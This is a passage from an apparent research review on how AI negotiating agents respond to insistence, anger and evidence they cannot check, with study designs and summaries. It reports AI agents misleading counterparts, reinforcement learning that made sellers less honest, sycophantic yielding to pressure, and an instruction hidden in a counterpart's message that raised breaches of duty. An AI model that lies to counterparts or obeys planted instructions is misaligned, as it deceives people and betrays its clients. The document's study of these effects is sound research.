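Every version then continues, "My cost is $80, so I can't take less." Each opening is six words long and doesn't mention the price, the seller's finances or the agent's offers. A real experiment would need perhaps 20 openings for each tone, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd phrase.

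In half of the negotiations, the seller makes its statement once. In the other half, the agent's side asks twice more and gets the same answer each time. The instructions explain that every seller who makes the claim would repeat it if asked, so the repetitions have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the offer.

The researcher also varies whether the claim is true, drawing the seller's cost so that claims are true as often as the table specifies. If half the invoices were misleading instead, the agent's instructions would be wrong. The agent sees the same text either way, so its average offer should be the same for true and false claims. A difference would mean that something in the text reveals whether the claim is true, which could easily happen if another language model played the seller and knew its own cost.

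### What the comparisons measure

Let Y be the average final offer for a given combination of evidence and tone. Three estimates matter most:

responsiveness to evidence = Y(invoice, neutral) − Y(bare claim, neutral)

deference to anger = Y(bare claim, angry) − Y(bare claim, neutral)

protection = deference with a bare claim − deference with an invoice

For an ideal observer, responsiveness is $40 and the other two are zero. Protection is a statistical interaction, and it is positive if proof makes an agent less sensitive to anger. The table shows invented averages for six kinds of agent.

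| Agent | Bare claim, neutral | Bare claim, angry | Invoice, neutral | Invoice, angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | $40 | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Follows evidence and also yields to anger | $40 | $50 | $70 | $80 |
| Yields to anger only when there is no proof | $40 | $55 | $80 | $80 |
| Yields to anger and ignores evidence | $45 | $65 | $45 | $65 |
| Never moves | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
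| Pays whatever the seller asks | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |

The last two agents would score perfectly in an experiment that varied only tone, because anger doesn't affect either of them. Varying the evidence would show that one never learns from anything and the other overpays everyone.

Testing a warm tone as well as an angry one helps to show why an agent yields. An agent that treats emotion as a clue to the seller's limit, as people in van Kleef's experiments seemed to, should offer more to an angry seller and less to a warm one. An agent that is disposed to please might offer more to both.

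Proof may only appear to protect the third agent from the seller's anger. Every seller accepts $80, so an agent that already offers $80 has no reason to go higher, however angry the seller gets. To leave room for the offer to rise, the researcher can add a condition in which the platform's invoice proves a cost of $40 but the seller still insists on $80. The correct offer is then $40 whatever the seller's tone. If anger still raises the offer, proof isn't protecting the agent. The researcher can also check the agent's estimate of the seller's cost, which can keep rising after the offer has stopped.

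If the agent can pay to check the claim, whether the claim is true begins to matter. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, a study of how models respond to users who disagree with them, use two measures that would suit this version. Let H be the share of true claims to which the agent concedes, F the share of false ones, and z the function that converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve:

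discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to concede: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

An agent that concedes to 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of −0.38. An agent that concedes to 64% of true claims and 7% of false ones also has a d′ of about 1.8, but a c of 0.56. The second agent is much less willing to concede, but about as good at telling true claims from false ones.

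### How many negotiations are enough

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a difference of 5 points between two tones, where a point is 1% of the $48 average surplus. Five points are then worth $2.40. If offers within a cell (one combination of evidence and tone) have a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 250 negotiations per cell

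or about 2,250 for all nine. The researcher can split each cell evenly between single and repeated statements without adding any negotiations. The effect of repetition is then easier to detect than the effect of tone in a single cell, because it compares about 1,125 negotiations with 1,125 others.

A standard deviation of 20 points is reasonable if offers vary smoothly, but in this example a sensible agent offers either $40 or $80. If 30% of offers in a cell are $80 and the rest are $40, the standard deviation is 38 points, and each cell needs about 920 negotiations. A pilot run should establish the standard deviation before the main experiment.

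Protection is harder to estimate because it is a difference between two differences. With the 20-point standard deviation, detecting 5 points of protection requires about 500 negotiations per cell. If anger raises offers by 5 points and proof halves that effect, detecting the 2.5-point change requires about 2,000 per cell. With 250 per cell, researchers could therefore find clear deference and still be unable to tell whether proof reduces it.

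Testing several comparisons also increases the number of negotiations needed. Comparing anger and warmth with the neutral tone at each level of evidence takes six tests. With the simplest correction for multiple testing, each cell needs about 390 negotiations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes sample-size calculations and more efficient corrections.

Pairing reduces the number of negotiations needed. The researcher can test each product with the same instructions in all nine cells and compare offers product by product, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparisons between models. If offers for the same product in two tones have a correlation of 0.5, 125 products estimate the difference between those tones as precisely as 250 unpaired negotiations per cell.

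Running 25 products ten times each is not equivalent to running 250 different products once, because repeated runs of one product resemble each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, an effect that appears to be two standard errors from zero is really only one. The paper's remedy is to resample whole questions, and here the researcher would resample whole products.

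Existing negotiation experiments are often smaller than this. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) varied language, persona and urgency, with 432 negotiations per model across 12 combinations. With a standard deviation of 20 points and 36 negotiations in each combination, comparing two combinations could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Pooling all the negotiations at each level of urgency would lower that minimum to about 7 points.

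### What could go wrong

**Tone may be evidence.** If an agent has learned from ordinary text that angry sellers tend to have higher costs, it may raise its estimate of an angry seller's cost without any deference. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the same problem with human subjects. For example, calling an imaginary country a democracy also changes people's beliefs about where it is.

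Language models have this problem too. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper and varied the price of 40 groceries. At higher prices, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. Its purchases rose and then fell as the price increased, while those of about 1,000 human respondents fell steadily.

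The remedy is to tell the agent that tone is random. The instructions could say that the marketplace's software rewrites every seller's message in a randomly chosen style, so anger is equally likely from high-cost and low-cost sellers (a likelihood ratio of 1). A second group of agents should do the task without this explanation. Any effect of anger that disappears with the explanation was probably inference, and any effect that remains is better evidence of deference. To check that the model has understood the instructions, the researcher should also ask separate copies of it whether high-cost sellers are more likely to sound angry in this marketplace.

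**Rewording may change more than tone.** In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), AI buyers and sellers with assigned emotions bargained over 350 products. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations and happy ones in 28.91%. But the anger prompt also told agents to "respond firmly" and "resist aggressive discount requests", while the happiness prompt asked for a cooperative tone. Deal rates changed little when the researchers gave only the name of the emotion, but the agents still chose their own offers, so a seller facing an angry buyer faced different offers as well as different language. Using a scripted seller avoids this, as does fixing the price before a model writes the message, which is the procedure in *TERMS-Bench*.

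A model may react to any change of wording, even when the offer is the same. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) changed the patient's gender in medical questions, the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer almost as often (14.1%). When they reanalysed an earlier study of patients' gender and writing style against this kind of baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The negotiation experiment therefore needs several neutral versions of the message, with about as many words differing between any two of them as between each one and the angry version. Anger has an effect of its own only if it changes the model's offers more than these rewordings do.

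Models may also move their offers toward $80 just because they have seen the number. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) inserted wrong answers into questions without attributing them to anyone, and models abandoned correct answers 66.5% of the time. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised this only to 79.4%. A listing that shows a price of $80 with no message from the seller would be a useful control for this effect.

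**The agent may recognise a test.** Few real buyers get a table of how often sellers lie, so an agent that sees one may suspect an experiment and be more careful than usual. This would make deference look smaller than it is. Gui and Toubia suggest revealing the experimental design to the model to prevent unwanted inferences, but that would make this problem worse. The marketplace's random rewriting is a compromise, because it gives the agent the fact it needs without mentioning an experiment. The researcher can also present the percentages as ordinary marketplace statistics and ask the agent afterwards what it thought the task was for. If deference is much weaker among agents that mention a test, the average for all agents probably understates it.

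**The agent may have been instructed to be agreeable.** An agent told to be cooperative, or to reach a deal if at all possible, may pay $80 to follow that instruction. The basic instructions should state only that the agent earns $100 minus the price if there is a deal and nothing otherwise. To study how deployed agents behave, a researcher can then add a line about courtesy in a separate condition and measure how much it changes the effect of tone.

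**Asking about beliefs may change them.** When people repeatedly state an attitude, it tends to strengthen. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether asking models for a confidence score with each answer made them harder to persuade, and suggests that the extra task may instead interfere with maintaining a belief. In a negotiation, asking an agent for a probability could also prompt a calculation it would otherwise have skipped. The safest method is to copy the conversation just before the last offer, then ask one copy for a probability and the other for a price.

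### MixTalk

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests how language models handle claims of mixed credibility. In its game, MixTalk, one model (the sender) knows the facts and another (the receiver) has to estimate them. The three settings are job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car sales, where the seller is the sender and the buyer is the receiver.

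Each car has 12 attributes in the small version of the game and 24 in the large one, all scored from 0 to 4. The buyer can check half of them, such as the service records, but not the other half, such as how gently the owner drove. A round has three steps:

1. The seller decides which attributes to mention and what to say about them. It pays for each claim, may lie, and adds a short statement in its own words.
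2. The buyer pays to check a few of the checkable attributes, at most two to four in the small version and three to eight in the large one. Some checks are unreliable.
3. The buyer estimates every attribute. It earns more for accuracy and less for each check it bought.

The seller does best if the buyer's estimates are accurate for some attributes and high for others. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the seller loses its whole reward for persuasion. Both sides know these rules and how the attributes are correlated.

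Five models played both roles against each other, with 90 rounds per pairing at each size. Mahmud and colleagues measured a receiver's *skepticism* as the share of attributes for which it rejected the sender's claim, weighted by each attribute's importance. *Paranoia* counts only the rejected claims that were true. The table gives the receivers' results in the small version.

| Receiver | Accuracy | Skepticism | Paranoia | Cost of checks | Score |
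|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The receivers were about equally accurate, so nearly all the difference in their scores came from what they spent on checks. Mahmud and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1 mini's last place to poor strategic reasoning, but it judged the facts as well as most of the others and wrongly rejected the fewest true claims. It came last because it spent far too much on checks. GPT-5-mini scored highest, despite showing the most misplaced distrust, because it bought the fewest checks.

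Good senders were often poor receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders but ranked fourth as a receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was a strong receiver and the weakest sender. Kimi's frequent lies about checkable facts worked well in the small version, but receivers caught more of them in the large one. Gemini mostly withheld information, omitting about half of the attributes by weight in the small version, which made receivers more suspicious.

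Mahmud and colleagues also varied credibility directly, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. The sender lied and exaggerated much more when claims carried no penalty and nobody could check them. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver was most accurate when it saw the truth automatically and least accurate when it could check nothing, and it rejected more true claims as credibility fell. Because the sender changed its messages each time, the comparison shows how the whole exchange responds to credibility, not how one receiver would treat the same message with and without proof.

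A final experiment gave the Grok receiver a limit on its spending on checks and information about how often the most successful receivers had checked each attribute. It then faced the same sender messages as before. Its score rose by 0.8% in the small version and 6.5% in the large one, mainly because it bought fewer checks.

MixTalk can't show whether tone sways a receiver, because the sender writes its own statement and a more persuasive statement may come with different claims. The researchers did rate how convincing the statements were, but four of the five models scored between 3.7 and 4.0 out of 5, which leaves little variation to study. The researchers also warn the receiver in its instructions that the statement may be strategic, which may reduce any deference. There is no price to concede, and the sender can't insist because it speaks only once.

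Paranoia is also a measure of outcomes, so it can't show whether distrust was unwarranted. If 70% of sellers who claim a high cost are lying, a careful buyer will also reject the claims of the honest 30%. MixTalk would count those rejections as paranoia, although the evidence justified them.

The game could still be used to test tone. Mahmud and colleagues have already replayed stored messages to a receiver. Another researcher could keep the claims in those messages, rewrite only the statements in neutral, warm and angry tones, and see whether the estimates change. In the large version of the game, the receiver may have little besides the sender's rhetoric for judging one attribute, the risk of flood damage in the used-car setting.

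### The closest newer experiments

*Faithful Delegates?* by Liu (2026) is the negotiation study that comes closest to varying credibility and tone separately. It tested 17 open-weight models that bargained for a client, over such things as refunds and deposits, against a scripted counterpart. The counterpart used several tactics in each situation, some of which changed only its language and not its pattern of concessions. False urgency and an invented legal or policy limit each changed the share of negotiations in which the agent breached a duty to its client by at most one percentage point, and neither change was statistically significant. Hiding an instruction to the agent in the counterpart's message raised that share by 16 percentage points.

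This is some evidence that unsupported claims and pressing language don't always work. But the experiment mainly measured whether the agent broke a rule, for instance by revealing its client's limit, and an agent could pay far too much without breaking any rules. The counterpart also never proved its limit, so the experiment can't show whether proof changes the effect of pressure.

Other studies vary wording or evidence in factual questions. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented 18 small models with false claims in 19 forms. Formal and child-directed tones and appeals to authority were unusually persuasive, but each form changed only one feature, so the study doesn't show how tone and authority combine. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) crossed four levels of authority, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with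 four qualities of evidence, but didn't vary tone. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) crossed four amounts of evidence with four ways of asking, three of which put pressure on the model.

Basta and colleagues ran two experiments with seven models to test the effects of how forcefully a demand is worded and what support is offered for it. In the first, users disputed the models' answers to factual questions. Four raters who didn't know the experiment's design had scored how much pressure each sentence applied. Stronger wording made only one model significantly more likely to concede, and it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to concede. Five of the seven models were more likely to concede when the user cited a textbook the model couldn't consult than when the user simply disagreed.

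In the second experiment, users asked a customer-support agent to change an account's email address, which it was allowed to do only if the system had confirmed their identity. The users applied the same pressure whether or not the system had confirmed it. Five models never made the change in 960 conversations each without confirmation, but made it at least 98% of the time with confirmation. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, had abandoned correct answers under pressure in the first experiment.

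A reliable record seems to have protected these models against pressure. But they were told exactly what to do with the record and only had to decide yes or no, whereas a buying agent that sees a supplier's invoice still has to work out how much to pay.

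## How AI negotiators respond to insistence they cannot check

If an agent reliably pays more to sellers who refuse to lower their price, sellers who could accept less have a reason to refuse too. In the earlier example, the agent values the item at $100, the seller's cost is $40 with probability 0.7 and $80 otherwise, and the agent has offered $60. Suppose the seller now knows that if it refuses, the agent will raise its offer to $80 with probability y and otherwise drop to a final offer of $40. Neither side loses anything by waiting.

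A high-cost seller always refuses $60. A low-cost seller makes $20 by accepting. If it refuses, it makes $40 when the agent goes up to $80 and nothing when the agent drops to $40, so its average profit is $40 × y, where y is the probability that the agent goes up. Refusing pays better whenever y is above ½.

An agent that always yields (y = 1) therefore gets a refusal from every seller, pays $80 and earns $20. An agent that never yields (y = 0) buys from every low-cost seller at $60 and from no others, so it earns 0.7 × $40 = $28 on average.

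If the agent yields half the time, a low-cost seller makes $20 on average whether it accepts or refuses. This is the equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which 3/14 of low-cost sellers refuse and either last offer earns the agent an average of $20. Low-cost sellers who refuse make up 15% of all sellers, and high-cost sellers, who all refuse, make up another 30%. The agent gains $40 from each of the 55% who accept and an average of $20 from the 45% who refuse, so its average gain is $22 + $9 = $31.

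| Chance that the agent yields | Low-cost sellers who refuse $60 | Probability of high cost after a refusal | Negotiations with no deal | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 0.30 | 0% | $20 |
| 50% | 3 in 14 | 0.67 | 15% | $31 |
| 0% | None | 1.00 | 30% | $28 |

If the agent always yields, a refusal provides no evidence about the seller's costs. Only high-cost sellers refuse an agent that never yields, so a refusal then proves that the seller's costs are high, but the agent doesn't use this information and loses deals worth $20 each. The agent's average gain is highest at y = ½. It is 28 + 6y below that point and 42 − 22y above it, so yielding slightly too often reduces the gain more than yielding slightly too rarely.

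Always yielding earns less as sellers learn to exploit it. The rule earned $31.90 when only 15% of low-cost sellers refused $60, but that figure falls to $20 as the rest learn to refuse. An agent that defers to tone can be exploited in the same way. Suppose it yields to 80% of angry refusals and 20% of calm ones. If half the refusals are angry, it yields at the ideal overall rate of 50%. But once sellers notice the difference and all sound angry, its average gain drops to $24.40.

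Sellers might learn an AI agent's rule faster than a person's, because copies of one model can negotiate for thousands of buyers. In *TERMS-Bench*, bargaining style varied much more between models than between counterpart families. Sellers may therefore be able to use what they learn from one buyer's agent on others that use the same model.

### Misleading claims that won nothing

Miceli-Barone and colleagues have some of the most detailed evidence on whether current agents yield to claims they can't check. They had five models buy and sell ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, with the same model playing both sides. The two sides had up to six rounds to agree, and both earned nothing if they failed. The experiment had four information conditions: both sides knew both price limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. A party that didn't know the other's limit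 knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations in each condition.

Standard models of bargaining with one-sided private information predict that the informed side will capture most of the surplus, although they describe somewhat different procedures. The opposite happened with all five models:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share | Buyer's and seller's shares when both knew both limits |
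|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 52% and 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 56% and 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 53% and 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 50% and 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 56% and 43% |

The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), with 1 meaning misleading without technically lying. Their averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. The judge also rated how readily the uninformed agents trusted what they couldn't verify, with 2 meaning they weighed claims critically and 4 meaning they trusted completely. Those averages ranged from 2.25 to 2.69.

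This is weak evidence of credulity. A second judge, GLM 5.2, scored the uninformed buyers of three models slightly below 2, and the two judges gave the same credulity score only 55% to 64% of the time. Both judges could see the true limits, so they knew which claims were false when they rated how much an agent should have doubted them. The prices, which don't depend on either judge, show no sign that misleading claims got better prices for the agents who made them.

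The offers explain more than the ratings do. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $2.60 for a bag of rice and the seller will accept no less than $1.80. If we apply the averages for all five models to this case, a buyer and seller who know both limits open at about $1.90 and $2.50 and finish near $2.17. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit opens at about $1.57, which is too low for the seller to accept. The informed seller opens slightly lower than before, at about $2.46, and they finish near $2.07. The uninformed buyer concedes more than an informed one would, but it opens so much lower that it still pays less.

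About two thirds of uninformed buyers' opening bids were below the seller's true limit, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to Schelling's commitments, because it kept the agent in a tough bargaining position that a better-informed agent would have abandoned. But a real commitment would have held, and these agents moved far from their opening bids in later rounds.

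The informed seller's behaviour is especially useful for separating learning from yielding. This seller already had the buyer's limit of $2.60, so a bid of $1.57 added no information about that limit and can't have justified softer offers on those grounds. The seller might still have softened its offers in case the buyer was stubborn and the six rounds ran out, but buyers who raised their bids every round gave it little reason to.

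To measure the messages' effect, the researchers reran GPT-5.2 with each side seeing only the other's offers. When only the seller was informed, the price was below an even split by 18% of the surplus with messages and 9.5% without them, so about half of the uninformed buyer's advantage disappeared. The uninformed seller's advantage fell only slightly, from 7.3% to 5.6%.

Removing both sides' messages raised the price. If the informed seller's claims had been persuading the buyer to pay more, the price should have fallen. Either the buyer's own messages had been helping the buyer, or the seller's messages had been leading the seller to concede more. The experiment can't show which, because it removed both at once. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-contract bargaining with private information, found that its main patterns persisted when agents could exchange only structured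 offers.

The result may be specific to this setup. Each side's range was one half of a fixed price band, so both sides always knew that a worthwhile deal existed, and an extreme opening bid carried no penalty. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not show the reversal.

### What training for profit changed

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and did not depend on honesty. They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, and tested each trained agent against the untrained model.

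In the condition they had trained on, where they knew the seller's limit, trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus. Trained sellers raised it by 35% (GRPO) or 47% (CISPO) of the surplus. Honesty also fell, by about 0.35 points for buyers and by 0.44 and 0.72 points for sellers. The price effects went in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000.

With the CISPO-trained seller, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit. Deals close at the midpoint between the bid and the ask, and only once the bid reaches the ask, so an untrained buyer could overpay only by bidding more than the item was worth to it. No belief about the seller could justify such a bid, because the buyer could have bought on the open market at its limit. These overbids are some of the clearest evidence of unwarranted concession in this literature, although the buyer was a small model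 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Training did not consistently make the buyers dependent on messages. Without messages, the CISPO-trained buyer lost nearly all its advantage in its training condition, and the price went from 22% of the surplus below an even split to 1% below. The GRPO-trained buyer kept an advantage of about 15% in that condition with or without messages, but it lost most of its advantage without them when each side knew the other's limit.

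The CISPO-trained seller still got high prices without messages, but far fewer buyers agreed to them. In its training condition, the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 76% to 30%. When the buyer was the informed side, that share fell from 63% to 2.5%. The messages seem to have helped the buyer accept the price rather than helped set it.

The sellers' messages need not have been forceful. In one printed negotiation over a bag of salt, with a CISPO-trained model on both sides, the seller wrote that it wanted a fair price benefiting both parties and asked for $7.00, so any pressure came from the price it named. The buyer paid $6.50, although its limit was $6.17.

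Training one model to play both roles against itself didn't produce even splits either. Prices moved in the seller's favour, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and in some conditions the two sides' combined gains fell by as much as 14% of the surplus.

### Knowing more and conceding more

Cosentino and colleagues also found that knowledge did not help the side that had it. They had AI agents negotiate the sale of a car under a contract with ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. Each agent cared about some terms more than others. In some conditions, an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The main experiments used the model Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition.

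Telling the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average score from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's score fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that the seller didn't benefit than that it lost. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 gave nearly the same gain for the buyer and a smaller loss for the seller.

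The agents had understood the information. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the other side's priorities with over 70% accuracy. Sellers then moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, but usually got nothing in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave up its preference instead.

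This resembles yielding, but some of the accommodation may have been obedience to the instructions. They told agents that "Making a deal is important!" and warned that a counterpart who kept rejecting certain terms might be unable to accept them, which amounted to telling agents to treat insistence as evidence of a real limit. Each agent's walk-away point was also the worst possible contract, so almost any deal was better than none. However, the instructions also told informed agents never to give things away for free, and the sellers largely ignored that.

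In one test, each agent had to write down before every offer what it would give and what it would demand in return. Each plan made sense on its own, but the plans often worked against each other. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering free accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Deals came no closer to the most efficient ones, and the share of failed negotiations among informed pairs rose from 13% to 20%.

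### A frontier agent against business students

A strong model can still be hard to beat. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When the students were selling a small property and only the price was open, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the $200,000 surplus across 68 negotiations. The students also negotiated a job offer with seven terms, right after extra coaching, and took 53.8% across 40 negotiations, which was not significantly different from an even split.

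GPT-5 evidently conceded no more on price than the students did. But these averages cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, and nobody told the students to be stubborn. Each student could also make only one deal, so they had no chance to learn how GPT-5 responds to a refusal and return with a different approach, as a seller exploiting a known rule would.

The same project tested whether models could recognise when no deal was possible. A buyer needed complete freedom over how to use a site, but the seller would not sell at any price unless the site's current use continued, so the right response was to walk away. Of 232 models that could run the test, 149 walked away in all six attempts. The other 83 agreed at least once to a deal that violated a firm requirement of one side. Many of the 232 were small or old, and the 13 models chosen for the main study rarely accepted a deal worse than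 walking away.

Zhu and colleagues also measured lying, using another model to count false factual claims. Twelve of the 13 models lied more often when price was the only issue than when there were several. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.23 to 0.50 false claims per message, and o4-mini from 0.06 to 0.47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargaining leaves little to argue about except costs, urgency and rival quotes, none of which the other side can check.

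Lying was associated with only slightly better results. In 3,270 deals with several terms, an agent that told about 0.6 more lies per message than its counterpart took roughly 2 percentage points more of the surplus. This is a correlation, and it comes from the negotiations where claims were easier to check. But if these agents had readily conceded to whatever they were told, the liars should have gained more.

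### Deference, anchoring, eagerness or poor planning

At least four explanations could account for agents conceding more than they should.

Agents plausibly defer to insistence, but deference is hard to isolate in these results. Two findings support it: the CISPO-trained buyer needed messages to get its low prices, and agents in *TERMS-Bench* earned less when a counterpart's wording carried information. But informed agents gained nothing from misleading claims, and in Liu's experiments false urgency and invented limits had almost no effect on whether agents broke their duties. An agent might also defer to a stubborn offer rather than to forceful language, and removing the messages wouldn't reveal that.

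Anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first number mentioned, fits more of the evidence. In the car negotiations, the first price proposed predicted the final price well, while the importance each side attached to price predicted it poorly. The uninformed agents' extreme openings fit the same pattern. But in both studies the agents chose their own opening prices. If the buyer happened to be tougher throughout a run, the opening and final prices would both be lower, even if the opening had no influence on the final price. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to assign opening prices at random.

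An agent that is eager to close deals might concede to any counterpart, whether or not the counterpart insists. The 83 models that agreed to impossible deals suggest such eagerness, as does the behavior of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. In *Who Should Know What?*, Sonnet tried to accept a deal that would leave it worse off in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information, 5 of 90 with coarse information, and none of 90 with full information. Safeguards blocked all 13 attempts. Sonnet always knew its own value or cost, so it could have recognized these losses despite its uncertainty about the counterpart. The deal rates of 97.5% to 100% in the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues are weaker evidence of eagerness, because a profitable deal always existed there and failing to agree earned nothing.

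The last explanation is poor planning, and it best accounts for agents that had the right information but didn't benefit from it. Some models also couldn't do the basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 reported its own payoff correctly in only 5% of the *PieArena* deals with several terms, so it could hardly have known how much its concessions reduced that payoff. But arithmetic doesn't explain every failure, because GPT-5.2 got every payoff right and still kept only a third of the surplus as an informed seller in a game where the payoff was a simple subtraction.

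Anchoring and poor planning probably explain most of these results. Eagerness also contributes in weaker models and where the instructions encourage it. Deference may still matter, especially with a counterpart that insists more than these did. Stronger models than those in these studies are now available, and they may plan better.

### The limits of self-play

Most of this evidence comes from self-play, where copies of one model bargain with each other. Self-play can't show whether a model is a strong or weak negotiator overall, because if its buyers concede too easily, its sellers gain exactly what the buyers lose. All five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested averaged close to half the surplus because each played both sides and nearly always reached a deal. The similar averages therefore don't rule out that dishonesty could help the less honest models against a different model.

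Copies of a model may also share habits, such as meeting in the middle, that a different opponent wouldn't have. Claude Opus 4.5's results show how much the opponent can matter. When it negotiated a job with a copy of itself, the two created less total value than pairs of students did. Against other models, without extra planning tools, it ranked first in negotiations with several terms but eleventh of 13 when only price was at stake.

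For studying insistence, the most serious gap is that these models seldom insist. They claim a limit and then lower their price in the next round, so an agent facing one rarely has to interpret repeated refusals. They also tend not to exploit the information they have, so an agent could look safe in self-play because its counterpart never took advantage of its weakness.

Scripted counterparts can fill this gap if their wording varies separately from their concessions. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes an "unyielding" seller instructed to refuse almost every offer and use firm, resolute language. This is a demanding test, but a buyer that overpays could be responding to either the refusals or the wording. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) separates the two. Its counterpart concedes on a fixed schedule, and several of its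 tactics change only the wording, such as claiming that an offer will expire when it actually keeps improving. The counterpart also uses any limit the agent reveals, which makes it harsher than most AI negotiators.

A simpler test would use a scripted seller that refuses $60 in the same words each time, and would record how often the agent then offers $80. With 400 negotiations, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. If the agent raises its offer clearly more than half the time, a low-cost seller that knows this should always refuse. Repeating the test with an angry refusal would show whether sellers could also gain by changing their tone.

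## Reducing unwarranted concessions without blocking updating

An agent that never raises its offer can't give in to pressure, but it also can't act on evidence that a higher price is justified, such as an invoice. Anyone who trains an agent to concede less therefore has to check whether it still responds to such evidence.

### What training against pressure can damage

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using factual questions and four small open-weight models. When a model answered correctly, they named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. They counted how often each model dropped a correct answer under pressure (yielding) and how often the note led it to correct a wrong one.

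Before training, the two Llama models yielded on 71% and 74% of the questions on average, Gemma-3-4B on 50% and Qwen3-8B on 17%. With the note, the four models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors. When the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, they corrected 40% to 56%.

The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. Some pairs rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, and others rewarded correcting an error after reading a note. A joint version of the training used both kinds. The table gives the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on three of the four question sets.

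| Questions | Training | Yielding | Correction with a note | Correction when the note is the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| True-or-false claims | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Obscure facts | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Obscure facts | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Maths problems | Against pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
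| Maths problems | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On true-or-false claims, training against pressure did more harm than good. Before training, the model corrected about 80% of its errors on these claims when it saw a note. Afterwards, it probably corrected only about a quarter. Joint training avoided that loss but made the model yield more on maths problems. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, joint training improved one measure but worsened another, although in one of the 7 the decline was only half a point. Qwen3-8B yielded little to begin with, and training against pressure made it yield more on all four question sets.

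The results for obscure facts show that the trade-off isn't inevitable. They also suggest a partial explanation for the large loss on true-or-false claims. To correct an obscure fact, the model has to find the answer in the note, whereas a model that has misjudged a true-or-false claim becomes right just by switching. Some of the apparent correction before training may therefore have been the same indiscriminate switching that the training was meant to remove.

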